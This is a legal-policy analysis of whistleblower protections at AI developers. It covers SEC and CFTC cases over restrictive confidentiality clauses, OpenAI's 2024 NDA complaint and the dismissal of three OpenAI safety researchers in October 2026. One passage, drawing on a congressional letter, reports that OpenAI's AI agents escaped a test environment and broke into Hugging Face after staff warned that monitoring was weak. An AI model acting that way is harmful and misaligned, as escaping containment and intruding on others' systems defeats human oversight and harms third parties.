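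None of these is an AI safety program. The list doesn't include the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models, or any state attorney general. Freshfields describes the EU's approach as offering reporting channels and protection from retaliation, without financial incentives, so a person who writes to the EU AI Office should not expect a payment. Britain's tax authority pays for some tips, but the UK AI Security Institute is a research body that imposes no fines, so it has no recoveries to share.

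Awards set as a percentage of penalties are also poorly suited to safety reports. The existing programs reward people who help the government punish a violation, but a successful safety warning may leave nothing to punish. If a tester's warning persuades a company not to release a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, there is no penalty and so no award.

Some safety reports could still qualify for an award. An employee might learn that the company had sold a dangerous model to a buyer under US sanctions, which FinCEN's program could cover. More often, the company would have given investors a false assurance about safety. The employee could report that assurance to the SEC and the danger itself to the Commerce Department. Of those two reports, only the one to the SEC could lead to an award, so the waiver removes a financial incentive only for that one.

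That loss matters for safety too, because the SEC can compel a company to hand over documents, including internal test results. Lawyers also often take SEC whistleblower cases for a share of the award, so a tester who seems to have waived it may find it harder to hire one. Without a lawyer, the tester might never learn which other authorities could receive the report. This is the main reason to care about the waiver that former staff alleged in OpenAI's agreements in 2024.

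The waiver changes little for the report to the Commerce Department. The tester never stood to gain an award, and people who fear a catastrophe may not be thinking about money. Kokotajlo was willing to risk far more in OpenAI equity than most whistleblowers receive in awards. A clause could still stop the tester if it requires notice, omits the department as a recipient or covers only violations of law, and deleting an award waiver would not fix those problems.

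The corrections that companies make after an SEC case can unintentionally help such a tester. IDEX added language telling employees that they may disclose information to "any government agency" and collect any related award. As the SEC describes it, the new wording isn't limited to securities matters, or even to violations of law. An AI developer that adopted it would allow its staff to report dangerous but lawful conduct to the Commerce Department, although the rule behind the correction protects only communication with the SEC.

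## Exceptions that were too vague or too narrow at D. E. Shaw, J.P. Morgan and Two Sigma

IDEX and KBR added their broad exceptions in their settlements with the SEC. The SEC penalized other companies even though they already had an exception or had added one before it approached them. Comparing each exception with the promise it was supposed to limit usually shows which report it left out.

| Company and document | What the person promised or stated | What the exception allowed | What it left out |
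| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D. E. Shaw, employment agreement | No disclosure of confidential information without the firm's authorization | Disclosures that a law, court or agency required | Reports an employee chose to make |
| J.P. Morgan Securities, client release | Silence about the account and the settlement | Answers to a regulator's questions | Approaching the regulator first |
| CBRE, separation agreement | That the employee had filed no complaint | Filing a charge or joining an investigation | Complaints already filed |
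| Two Sigma, separation agreement | That the employee had filed no complaint | Future reports | Complaints already filed |
| Trafigura, employment and some separation agreements | No disclosure of confidential information | Disclosures that a law or court order required | Reports an employee chose to make |

### Disclosures that the law requires

D. E. Shaw is a New York investment firm that mainly manages hedge funds. From at least August 2011 to April 2019, new employees promised to keep its confidential information inside the firm. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of D. E. Shaw & Co, L.P* (2023), the exception covered only disclosures that the firm authorized or that a law, court or agency required.

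The agreement defined confidential information to include anything learned at work that could be "deleterious" to the firm if outsiders knew it. That clearly includes evidence of fraud. But the law doesn't normally require an analyst who finds such evidence to report it to the SEC. The analyst could answer an SEC order to produce information, but the SEC would first have to learn that the analyst had it.

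The firm's exit letters to certain investment professionals repeated the ban, and the only exception they mentioned was written authorization from the company. Someone who relied on the letter would not have known that the original agreement had an exception for legal requirements.

D. E. Shaw also made about 400 departing employees sign a release stating that they had filed no complaint with any government agency. The firm withheld deferred pay, sometimes worth millions of dollars, from those who didn't sign. It settled for $10 million in September 2023 without admitting or denying the findings.

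Unlike in the KBR and Guggenheim cases, the SEC knew of someone the wording had affected. The confidentiality terms in the employment agreement and the release at first discouraged one former employee from contacting SEC staff. One person's experience doesn't show how many others stayed quiet, but it is more direct evidence than the research on noncompete clauses.

### A good policy beside a bad contract

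D. E. Shaw had tried to fix the problem six years earlier. In March 2017, after a run of SEC cases against other companies, it emailed all its employees to say that nothing in any employment agreement or firm policy stopped them from contacting "any regulator or any other national, federal, state or local governmental agencies" about possible violations of law. It also told them they could hand over documents and didn't have to tell the firm. D. E. Shaw put similar wording in its code of ethics, handbook and internal reporting policy, and had employees acknowledge the code and the reporting policy every year.

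This exception is better than many that companies adopted after a settlement. It covers violations of any law, not just federal law, and "any regulator" could include a foreign one. But D. E. Shaw did not revise its template employment agreement until April 2019, or its release until June 2023, when the SEC was already investigating. The SEC treated the employment agreement as an impediment until the 2019 revision, so in its view the email and the policies had not fixed the problem in the signed agreement.

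An employee who left in 2016 would not have received the email. Someone who left in 2022 had probably seen the policies, but had to sign a release with a large payment at stake, and would have had to trust that an old email overrode the release.

D. E. Shaw still had a reasonable argument. If it had sued an employee for reporting to the SEC in 2018, the employee could have shown the judge the email, and the firm would probably have lost. The SEC's approach makes sense only if the test is what the documents lead an employee to believe, not who would win in court.

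Guggenheim Securities cited its parent company's permissive code of conduct in its defense, according to Workforce Bulletin, a blog by employment lawyers. The SEC rejected the defense because the firm's compliance manual was restrictive.

Regulatory and Compliance, a blog by the law firm Proskauer, lists whistleblower exceptions that the SEC has "cited with approval". One matches the exception in Guggenheim's code word for word, so the code's wording was not the problem. An AI developer could copy that exception into its own code of conduct and still have defective documents if an old manual or training slide requires staff to ask the lawyers first.

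### Permission to answer questions

J.P. Morgan Securities, a brokerage and investment advice business, applied its restriction to clients. It typically asked clients to sign a release when it gave them a credit or settlement of more than $1,000. According to the SEC (2024), at least 362 clients had signed since 2020, in return for between about $1,000 and $165,000.

The release required the client to keep everything relating to the account confidential. Its exception allowed clients and their lawyers to keep "responding to any inquiry about this settlement or its underlying facts" from the SEC, another government body or FINRA, the securities industry's self-regulatory organization. It also covered disclosures "as required by law". A client who had discovered hidden fees could therefore answer the SEC's questions about them but could not report them to the SEC unprompted.

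In another paragraph, clients promised not to "solicit others to institute any action or proceeding" against the firm over the account. If they broke this promise, which a client who asked the SEC to investigate arguably did, the firm could seek damages up to the settlement amount.

The firm reported some of these disputes to FINRA, as FINRA's rules require, but the SEC gave it no credit for doing so. A company's report contains the company's account, and the client may know something different.

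J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million, or about $50,000 for each client known to have signed. That is five times the rate the SEC applied to most of the companies it penalized for award waivers in September 2024. The SEC didn't explain the figure in its order, but the firm's size probably mattered.

In the same month as the award-waiver cases, the SEC settled with the broker-dealer Nationwide Planning Associates and two affiliated investment advisers. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *SEC Charges Broker-Dealer and Investment Advisers with Impeding Clients* reports that the three firms had asked 11 retail clients, whom they were compensating for losses, to sign releases.

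According to Troutman, confidentiality terms in the releases kept clients from "proactively" reporting to the SEC or other regulators, which suggests the same gap as at J.P. Morgan. Some releases also made clients affirm that they had not reported the dispute to any securities regulator and would not report it. The SEC divided the combined penalty of $240,000 among the firms based on their size and finances.

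Permission to answer questions helps even less when someone at an AI developer has a safety concern. Securities regulators inspect brokers and receive complaints from brokers' customers, so they may find out whom to question. A government body that works on AI safety can't ask about an alarming internal test if it doesn't know the test happened.

### Statements that no complaint exists

To receive separation pay from the real estate company CBRE, departing employees had to sign a statement that they had filed no complaint against it with any federal agency. The SEC (2023) found that CBRE used this term from 2011 to 2022, and the company settled for $375,000.

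After 2015, CBRE added an exception that preserved the employee's right to file a charge with the SEC, three other named federal bodies or a "comparable federal, state or local agency", and to take part in their investigations (quoted in Radical Compliance's *CBRE Busted on Pre-taliation Clauses*, 2023). Cooley PubCo (2023) reports that the SEC said the exception was "prospective in application" and so did not remedy the effect of the statement.

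The SEC's reading follows from the grammar. The exception removes prohibitions on filing a complaint, but the statement asserts a fact about the past and doesn't prohibit anything. An employee who had already complained could ask CBRE to delete the statement, but the request would reveal the complaint.

The SEC applied the same reasoning in January 2025 to the investment manager Two Sigma, whose separation agreements also had an exception. The National Law Review quotes the SEC as saying that the required statement "could identify whistleblowers" and could prevent them from receiving payments after they left.

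A company can fix this problem by deleting the statement, or by limiting it to lawsuits and other matters unrelated to reports to the authorities. The SEC's order describes how in 2023 D. E. Shaw added language about contacting regulators to its release, but doesn't mention removing the statement about past complaints. If the statement stayed, the Two Sigma case suggests that the new language was not enough.

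These statements can easily cover reports about AI. D. E. Shaw's covered complaints to "any governmental agency, department, or official" and to "any regulatory authority". If an AI developer used the same release, a tester who had complained to the Commerce Department or the EU AI Office would have to disclose the complaint or sign a false statement. Rule 21F-17(a) doesn't protect complaints to either body, but if the developer deleted the statement to satisfy the SEC, the tester would no longer face that choice.

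### The commodities regulator and Trafigura

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) has a rule worded almost identically to the SEC's, but it protects communication with CFTC staff about violations of commodities law. The agency first used it against a company in June 2024, in a settlement with the Houston commodity trader Trafigura Trading.

Between July 2017 and 2020, Trafigura's employment agreements and some of its separation agreements prohibited employees from sharing confidential information with outsiders. The CFTC's *In the Matter of Trafigura Trading LLC* (2024) found that they made no exception for regulators or law enforcement beyond disclosures "required by law or court order". This was the same gap as at D. E. Shaw. The CFTC concluded that wording that prohibits people from communicating with the agency violates the rule by itself.

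The CFTC (2024) also found that the terms had confused some current and former employees and so impeded their communications with the agency during its investigation of the company. The $55 million penalty is a poor measure of how seriously the agency took the contracts, because it also settled charges of market manipulation and trading on misappropriated information.

Trafigura agreed to state in its contracts that nothing in them prevents a complaint to, disclosure of information to, or "voluntary, lawful communication with" any federal, state or local "regulatory or law enforcement agency". This wording doesn't require a violation of law, which would help an AI employee report conduct that is dangerous but lawful. The list of recipients is less helpful because it leaves out foreign authorities, and a company could argue that a federal body that only tests AI models is neither a regulator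 nor a law enforcement agency.

### "As required by law" and "as permitted by law"

D. E. Shaw, J.P. Morgan and Trafigura all had an exception for disclosures that the law required. All three cases ended in settlements, which don't bind courts, but the agencies hardly need precedent to show that "required" excludes voluntary disclosures. The exception covers someone who must answer a subpoena or report under a statute, but not someone who volunteers information. Even where a law makes an AI company report a safety incident, an engineer who reports it personally is still a volunteer.

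A court would probably agree with the agencies that such a clause, as written, forbids the voluntary report, though it might decide that a company does not break the rule just by using the clause.

"As permitted by law" is harder to interpret. Suppose a tester wants to warn the Commerce Department about a dangerous model whose release breaks no law. If the phrase covers anything no statute forbids, the tester may send the warning. But the tester could then also tell many other people about the model, and the company would object that the exception had nullified the confidentiality clause.

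The company would prefer a narrower reading, in which the law permits only those disclosures that it protects despite a contract. The exception then adds no protection for the tester, because the law would protect those disclosures anyway. The tester has to research federal and state whistleblower law to find out what the contract allows. Like the wording in KBR's form, though, such wording automatically covers new statutes.

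The orders offer some evidence that general savings wording does not make a restrictive clause lawful. Guggenheim's parent had such wording in its code, separate from the exception that Proskauer lists. BrokeAndBroker's *SEC Sanctions Guggenheim Securities For Anti-Whistleblower Confidentiality Agreement* (2021) quotes the sentence, which said that the code should not restrict "any whistleblower protections under applicable laws". Health Net and BlackRock had also limited their waivers of whistleblower awards to what the law permitted.

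Trafigura may be the clearest example, but the evidence comes from a critic of the case. Pham (2024), in *Statement of Commissioner Caroline D. Pham Regarding Settlement Order with Trafigura Trading*, wrote that one of the company's job offer letters required written approval for disclosures but had two savings clauses, which voided any language that might violate a law. The order doesn't discuss the savings clauses, so it would be risky to treat the case as a considered ruling that such clauses fail.

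In each case, the savings wording also appeared alongside an express restriction, such as a duty to get approval or a waiver of awards, so none of the cases settles whether a plain confidentiality clause with the words "except as permitted by law" violates either agency's rule. The agencies' reasoning suggests they would object, since an employee could not tell from the clause that it was safe to report.

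### Whether the agencies read exceptions too strictly

Pham, then a CFTC commissioner, complained that the Trafigura order did not make clear which contracts needed "the magic words 'Commodity Futures Trading Commission'". The agency had issued no guidance on the rule in seven years, and Pham did not think SEC settlements gave fair notice to companies in a different market.

Another commissioner supported the settlement but criticized the contract charge in more detail. Mersinger (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger Regarding Settlement With Trafigura Trading*, argued that the rule forbids an "action" to impede communication, and that an agreement nobody enforces is not an action. Under the CFTC's whistleblower rules, "action" generally means a court or administrative proceeding. The rule also lists enforcing a confidentiality agreement as an example of a forbidden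 action, and Mersinger thought this example would be pointless if the agreement alone were already a violation.

The argument from the definition is weak because the rule also forbids threatening to enforce an agreement, and a threat is not a proceeding. The example still serves a purpose, since a company could break the rule once by imposing an agreement and again by suing over it. Mersinger's best evidence is the CFTC's 2016 proposal, which described the purpose of the rule as prohibiting "the enforcement of confidentiality" clauses. But the proposal also mentioned the KBR settlement in a footnote, so a careful lawyer had some warning that an agreement's wording alone might break the rule.

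Because the SEC's rule also forbids "any action to impede", a company fighting the SEC could use much of this argument. Defense lawyers have made similar complaints about the SEC. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *CFTC's Consent Order with Trafigura Trading* (2024) describes the SEC's cases as "expansively interpreting" the rule, and Kilpatrick Townsend titled its article on the Guggenheim case *SEC Sanctions Firm for Policies that (Theoretically Could Have) Curtailed Whistleblowers*.

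The agencies answer that contracts affect people before anyone enforces them. The SEC explained when it announced the CBRE settlement that employees must be able to contact it "without compromising their financial interests or the confidentiality protections" of its program. Employees sometimes notice these terms. JD Supra's *Implications of Two Recent SEC Enforcement Actions* describes a 2016 case in which several SandRidge Energy employees and officers had asked the company to modify a ban on voluntarily cooperating with government agencies.

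The complaint that the agencies are too strict is unconvincing for J.P. Morgan, CBRE and Two Sigma, because their exceptions did not cover the report in question even when read generously. It is more convincing for D. E. Shaw after 2017 and for Trafigura's offer letter, where a lawyer could have told the employee that a report was allowed, but the agencies expect employees to be able to see this without a lawyer.

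Some critics think the SEC is too lenient. NYU's *$10 Million Penalty Against D.E. Shaw a Major Step* argues for a separate penalty of $510,962 or $1,116,140 for each contract. At the lower figure, D. E. Shaw's roughly 400 releases alone would have cost the firm more than $200 million.

The strict approach also encourages lawyers to copy wording that has already passed. Proskauer warns that a small departure from it could lead to a costly case. One of the approved exceptions on the firm's list covers complaints to a federal, state or local agency "charged with enforcement of any law". If an AI developer copied that exception, it would cover reports to the SEC, but it might not cover a warning to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and it would not cover a warning to authorities in Brussels or London.

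## OpenAI's 2024 securities complaint and 2026 dismissals

By mid-2024 the SEC had used Rule 21F-17(a) against banks, manufacturers and a video game publisher, but it had announced no case against a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. On July 1, 2024, a lawyer for one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, asking the agency to bring such a case. The whistleblowers had recently filed a formal complaint with the agency, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The letter became public two weeks later, after the Washington Post obtained a copy.

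### The four alleged defects

The whistleblowers' law firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, alleged in a press release, *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses had no exception for telling the SEC about securities violations. A complaint that a company has deceived its investors criticizes the company, so a former employee could think the clauses forbade it even if it revealed no secret.

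Other terms allegedly required employees to get OpenAI's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities, as KBR's form had. Nicodemus reports in *Employees accuse OpenAI of illegal NDAs blocking whistleblower rights* that the letter also alleged that employees had to notify the company of communications with regulators. The agreements allegedly made employees waive whistleblower awards, as Health Net's agreements had.

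The remaining allegation, that OpenAI made employees keep the agreements themselves confidential, has no close match in the SEC's earlier cases against employers. If an agreement's consent requirement violates Rule 21F-17(a), the agreement is the main evidence of the violation, but an employee who shows it to the SEC breaches the contract. Secrecy also keeps employees from learning that their colleagues signed the same terms, and knowing this might have made them more willing to complain together.

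Legal Dive reports that the lawyers told the SEC OpenAI had made these agreements a condition of employment, severance and other payments. They said they had given the agency extensive documents, but the complaint stayed confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot easily check the allegations against the wording of the clauses, whereas they can in cases where the SEC has published orders.

The letter asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with a nondisclosure agreement, fine the company for all the improper ones, and make it tell past and current employees about their right to report. The lawyers also wanted OpenAI to compensate people it had harmed, such as those whose severance it withheld.

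### Grassley's questions and OpenAI's changes

Senator Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican with a long record of supporting whistleblowers, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on August 1, 2024. Grassley (2024) noted that Senate staff had already asked the company for records on July 19 and July 29, and gave it until August 15 to answer three questions.

Grassley asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms and requested copies of any updated agreements. He also asked how many SEC investigations the company had faced since 2023. On the consent requirement, he asked how many employees had requested OpenAI's permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, what they wanted to disclose, and whether the company had allowed it.

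If employees had followed the alleged term, OpenAI would have had a list of potential whistleblowers. A lack of requests would have been hard to interpret, because employees might have had nothing to report, reported without asking, or been too worried to ask.

An OpenAI spokesperson responded in a statement to the Washington Post, quoted by Legal Dive: "Our whistleblower policy protects employees' rights to make protected disclosures." The company had also changed its departure process to remove non-disparagement terms.

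OpenAI began making those changes before the letter. In May 2024, Vox reported that the company could take back the vested equity of departing employees who did not sign a non-disparagement agreement. Altman said shortly afterwards that he "did not know this was happening," according to Business Insider's *Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC* (2024). That same month, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released them from non-disparagement terms unless those terms were mutual. A letter published by Senator Schatz's office later asked the company to confirm that it would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements against current or former staff.

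The release was a real concession on the term that had attracted the most public anger, but it addressed only one of the four alleged defects. A former employee who is free to criticize OpenAI may still need the company's consent to give a regulator confidential information, and may still have waived any whistleblower award. The whistleblowers' lawyers evidently knew that OpenAI was changing its terms, because they called the agreements "prior" ones and asked the SEC to review the company's current efforts.

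The spokesperson's reliance on a policy is also a weak answer, since D. E. Shaw and Guggenheim Securities were penalized despite having permissive policies. OpenAI later published its internal policy on raising concerns, so outsiders can read it, including prospective employees. But the policy's promise about "protected disclosures", like a general savings clause, leaves employees to find out which disclosures are protected.

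The SEC would not confirm that it had received the complaint. It has not announced a case against OpenAI over the agreements, and none of the seven companies it penalized in September 2024 was an AI developer. The agency may have investigated and closed the matter, or it may never have opened an investigation.

A penalty would probably have been small for OpenAI. If 1,000 people had signed defective agreements, the usual September 2024 rate of $9,750 each would have come to $9.75 million. A public order would have mattered more, because it would have quoted the clauses and given every other developer's lawyers a reason to check their own.

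### Why the whistleblowers went to a securities regulator

The SEC could penalize OpenAI for the wording of its contracts alone, so the whistleblowers did not have to prove that any OpenAI model was dangerous or that the company had lied to anyone.

*Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* (Kohn, 2024) says that the complaint asked the SEC to investigate both the agreements and "the underlying issues or misconduct" that employees might have been too intimidated to disclose. The SEC has much less authority over those underlying issues than over the agreements, because it enforces securities law and has no general mandate to make AI safe.

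The lawyers tried to close this gap by citing President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. According to Legal Dive, they read the order as making every federal agency responsible for mitigating AI's substantial risks. The order may have given the SEC a good reason to take the complaint seriously, but it did not make an unsafe model a securities violation. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so a whistleblower could not make the same argument now.

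The complaint could still have helped with safety reports indirectly if it had led OpenAI to adopt an exception as broad as the one IDEX added.

### When a safety failure is also securities fraud

A tester who complains to the SEC about a model, rather than a contract, must point to a securities violation. The main antifraud rule forbids false or misleading statements about matters important to investors in connection with buying or selling securities. It covers shares in private companies as well as listed ones, so a developer can violate it while raising money from venture funds.

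OpenAI's testing of GPT-4o shows how much depends on what a company has said. Grassley's letter cites a Washington Post article reporting that OpenAI rushed its safety tests to meet a May 2024 launch date. Employees told the newspaper that the company had "squeezed" the process. Suppose this account is accurate and a tester wants to report it to the SEC.

If OpenAI had told investors nothing about its testing, the tester would probably have no securities violation to report. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that silence alone does not violate the antifraud rule's ban on misleading statements. A general assurance that the company takes safety seriously would not help the tester much either, because courts tend to treat such statements as too vague to mislead anyone. The tester would have a much better case if the company had told investors in a funding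 round that every model completes a specified set of tests before release, and then released this one without them.

Even then, the broken promise has to matter to a reasonable investor. A skipped test for biological weapons might well qualify, since an attack using the model could expose the company to lawsuits and new regulation. But a test could be very important for public safety and have little effect on share value, especially if the harm would fall on people who could never successfully sue.

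Under the SEC's whistleblower rules, a tester who reports a problem needs only a reasonable belief that the information relates to a possible securities violation, not proof of one. But a tester who has seen a bad test result may not know what the finance team told investors.

Under this route, each specific safety commitment gives a company's staff another statement to compare with what the company does, while staff at a developer that promises nothing have very little to report. Investors can reasonably care about that difference, but the danger to the public may be the same at both companies.

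Kohn has nevertheless described an anonymous, confidential complaint to the SEC or the CFTC as the safest way to report AI safety concerns or regulatory violations, according to Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024). This is good advice for someone who has evidence that a company misled investors. If someone's only evidence is a dangerous test result, the SEC might keep the report confidential but have no legal basis to act on it. Kohn's firm specializes in cases that can lead to awards, so it has a financial reason to prefer these agencies.

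### Protection from dismissal before and after a company lists

At a privately held developer, an employee who finds a misstatement to investors and raises it with a manager first can lose the Dodd-Frank Act's protection from retaliation.

In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Paul Somers, a vice president dismissed by a real estate company. He had reported suspected securities violations to senior management but not to the SEC. The statute defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the SEC, and the Court held that this definition determines who can sue for retaliation. The SEC's current rules also require the person to have reported to the agency in writing before the employer retaliated.

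The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects internal reports through section 1514A, a civil ban on retaliation placed in the federal criminal code. The section mainly covers companies whose securities are registered with the SEC or that must file reports with it, so it generally did not cover a private developer like OpenAI in 2024. Whistleblower Network News nonetheless lists it among the laws that OpenAI's agreements potentially violated, and wrongly calls it an obstruction of justice provision. A separate criminal provision, section 1513(e), applies to any employer that retaliates against someone for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal crime, but only a prosecutor can enforce it.

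| | Dodd-Frank Act | Sarbanes-Oxley Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employers covered | Private and listed | Mainly companies that are listed or file reports with the SEC |
| Who must receive the report | The SEC | A federal agency, Congress or a supervisor |
| What the report must concern | A possible securities violation | Certain frauds, or a violation of an SEC rule |
| First step after a dismissal | A lawsuit in federal court | A complaint to the Department of Labor within 180 days |
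| Lost pay | Twice the amount, with interest | The amount itself, with interest |

Anthropic's staff gained the protection in the right-hand column when the company listed its shares on November 19, 2026. An Anthropic engineer who tells a supervisor that the company has misled shareholders about a safety test no longer has to contact the SEC first to be protected. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, employees also cannot waive these rights by contract, and an employer cannot use an agreement made before the dispute to force such a claim into arbitration.

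The listing also gave employees more to report. A listed company publishes regular reports for investors, and employees can compare the statements in them with what they know. It also needs procedures for getting important information to the people who write those reports. The SEC's other charge against Activision Blizzard concerned a failure to have such procedures for misconduct complaints. If an Anthropic employee found that alarming test results never reached the people responsible for the company's disclosures, the employee could plausibly report a violation of the same SEC rule without identifying any false statement.

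That argument is untested for AI safety, and it still depends on what matters to investors. Honest disclosure could also reduce the number of reports it covers. If a prospectus warns that the company's models may cause catastrophic harm and that its tests may fail to detect the danger, a tester who sees that happen may have found no deception. The tester would then be reporting dangerous but lawful conduct, and neither statute protects such reports.

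The listing did not change Rule 21F-17(a), which already applied to Anthropic as a private company. Neither the Dodd-Frank Act nor the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects every internal warning about safety. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes one such warning, based on a letter from House Democrats. According to the letter, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Months later, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If OpenAI had dismissed the two employees for their warning, the Dodd-Frank Act would have protected them only if they had also gone to the SEC. Even at a listed company, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act would not have protected them unless their warning concerned fraud or an SEC rule.

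### The dismissals of October 2026

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI confirmed it had dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures". The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* (2026) reports that the alleged violations included work involving an external organization that evaluates AI models. The company said it had found a pattern of misconduct, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026).

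The three were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to examine the incident independently, and Korbak was the technical point of contact.

A week later Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. In it they say they never believed their dealings with outsiders went beyond what their jobs required. They call the Hugging Face investigation unprecedented, with internal policies "being developed in real time", and say that Korbak tried to follow those policies as they stood. The letter says that Balesni, who was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, checked with managers and removed sensitive details before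 sharing materials.

By contrast, OpenAI had given Wang access to an executive's email for recruiting and, according to the letter, failed to remove that access when asked. Wang then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. The three also deny leaking information for a September article in The Information about OpenAI's Astra model.

Their explanations of the dismissals go further than the letter. Korbak said OpenAI had given a reason only orally, which was the way Korbak had communicated with METR (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). Balesni wrote that the company had fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation" (quoted in ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

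OpenAI rejected this the next day. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". The company said its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the three had disclosed. It told Forlini's publication, Fortune, that there had been several violations of its rules on information, but gave no specifics and did not link the dismissals to METR.

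Later reports pointed to a different outsider. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking model designs to an outside expert over the messaging app Signal. Constantin identifies the expert as Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, and says OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats. The three deny sharing OpenAI's confidential information outside the company.

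Both accounts are hard to test. Disappearing messages are consistent with a leak or with an ordinary preference for privacy, and they leave less evidence for either side. OpenAI has the information that could settle the matter, but it may have legitimate reasons not to publish details about model designs or former staff. Without those details, its accusation is too general for the three to answer point by point.

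The public record partly supports OpenAI's narrower claim that it did not punish the dismissed employees for speaking out. In September, Balesni had posted that AI had a more than 10 percent chance of killing all humans, and Korbak had posted about being unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad to be allowed to say so. The letter also mentions a petition on pacing AI development that 394 OpenAI employees signed. If OpenAI had simply wanted to silence critics, it could have dismissed many other people.

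Still, OpenAI might tolerate staff who state opinions publicly but be much less tolerant of those who work closely with outside evaluators. The dismissals could then be about both information handling, as the company says, and safety work, as the three say. If the rules for working with evaluators were unclear, punishing people under them would discourage their colleagues from talking to evaluators, whatever OpenAI intended.

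Representative Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats sent Altman 11 sets of questions on October 29, with answers due by November 13. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also wanted OpenAI to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information.

### What the accounts leave out about the agreements

OpenAI has accused the three of breaking its policies, not of breaching a particular contract. Their letter doesn't mention their confidentiality agreements, so it is unclear what those agreements prohibited or what exceptions they contained. It is also unclear whether OpenAI offered them separation agreements or whether any of them signed one. All three have criticized the company publicly since leaving, which suggests that they either aren't bound by a non-disparagement clause or decided to ignore one.

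These gaps limit what can be learned from the case about OpenAI's revised terms. OpenAI could have corrected all four defects alleged in 2024 and still dismissed the three lawfully, because an exception for reports to the SEC is irrelevant to a dispute about METR or Greenblatt. Neither side has publicly mentioned a report to the SEC or any other government body. Without one, the Dodd-Frank Act would not protect the three from retaliation. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act would protect them only if OpenAI was a covered company and they had reported fraud or a violation of an SEC rule to a recipient listed in the Act.

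### Why an exception for government agencies does not cover METR

METR may understand a dangerous model better than most officials do, but it is a private nonprofit. It therefore doesn't fit the invented clause's "any federal agency" or KBR's "any governmental agency or entity". Trafigura's wording, which covers a federal, state or local "regulatory or law enforcement agency", excludes METR even more clearly. The same is true of Redwood Research and of a university laboratory.

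OpenAI's decision to bring METR in did not change this. Employees could share information with METR because the company had authorized them to, and a company can limit or withdraw its authorization. Suppose a developer lets an engineer give an evaluator the logs of one incident, and the engineer also sends logs showing the same fault in an unreleased model. The additional logs may be the most useful part of the investigation, but neither the authorization nor an exception for government agencies covers their disclosure.

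The engineer could send the additional logs to a government agency instead, if the exception covers that agency and the subject of the report. The agency could then ask the evaluator for help. This is slower, and the agency might not know what to ask, but the engineer would no longer need the employer's permission.

A developer could add private evaluators to its exception. The 2024 open letter from AI company staff made a similar request, for an anonymous process to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organization with relevant expertise. But a private organization may have no legal duty to protect what it receives, and its staff may later work for a competitor. If OpenAI's suspicion about model designs is correct, the company had good reason to keep the information secret. An exception for "any AI safety expert" would let employees disclose such information to almost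 anyone.

A narrower clause could name the evaluators, require them to keep trade secrets confidential, and let employees give them any information relevant to a serious danger without asking a manager each time. OpenAI already chooses its evaluators and signs contracts with them, so naming them would not be difficult. Korbak and colleagues make the more basic request that the company clearly explain how employees may work with outside safety organizations.

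The evaluators' own contracts matter too. According to the letter, Altman publicly committed on September 12 to giving independent evaluators continuing access like an employee's, and BNN Bloomberg reports that OpenAI was finalizing contracts with outside evaluators in October. An evaluator with that access would depend less on what employees dared to say, but its contract might forbid it to tell the government what it found, as AppFolio's contracts did with its consultants. Rule 21F-17(a) would protect a report to the SEC about a possible securities violation, but the evaluator would need an exception in its contract to report to anyone else.

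## Reports to US federal bodies and the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act

A tester who has evidence that a model is dangerous, but not that investors were misled, would most naturally write to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This small office is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's technical standards agency. It was originally the US AI Safety Institute and then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

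### What the Commerce Department's center can do with a warning

The center tests AI models for abilities that could threaten national security, especially in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons, so its staff could understand a technical warning better than most officials. But it depends on companies' cooperation. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing, and lists voluntary agreements, voluntary standards and evaluations among its tasks. The list includes no power to demand documents, fine a company or stop a release, and no channel for company insiders to report concerns.

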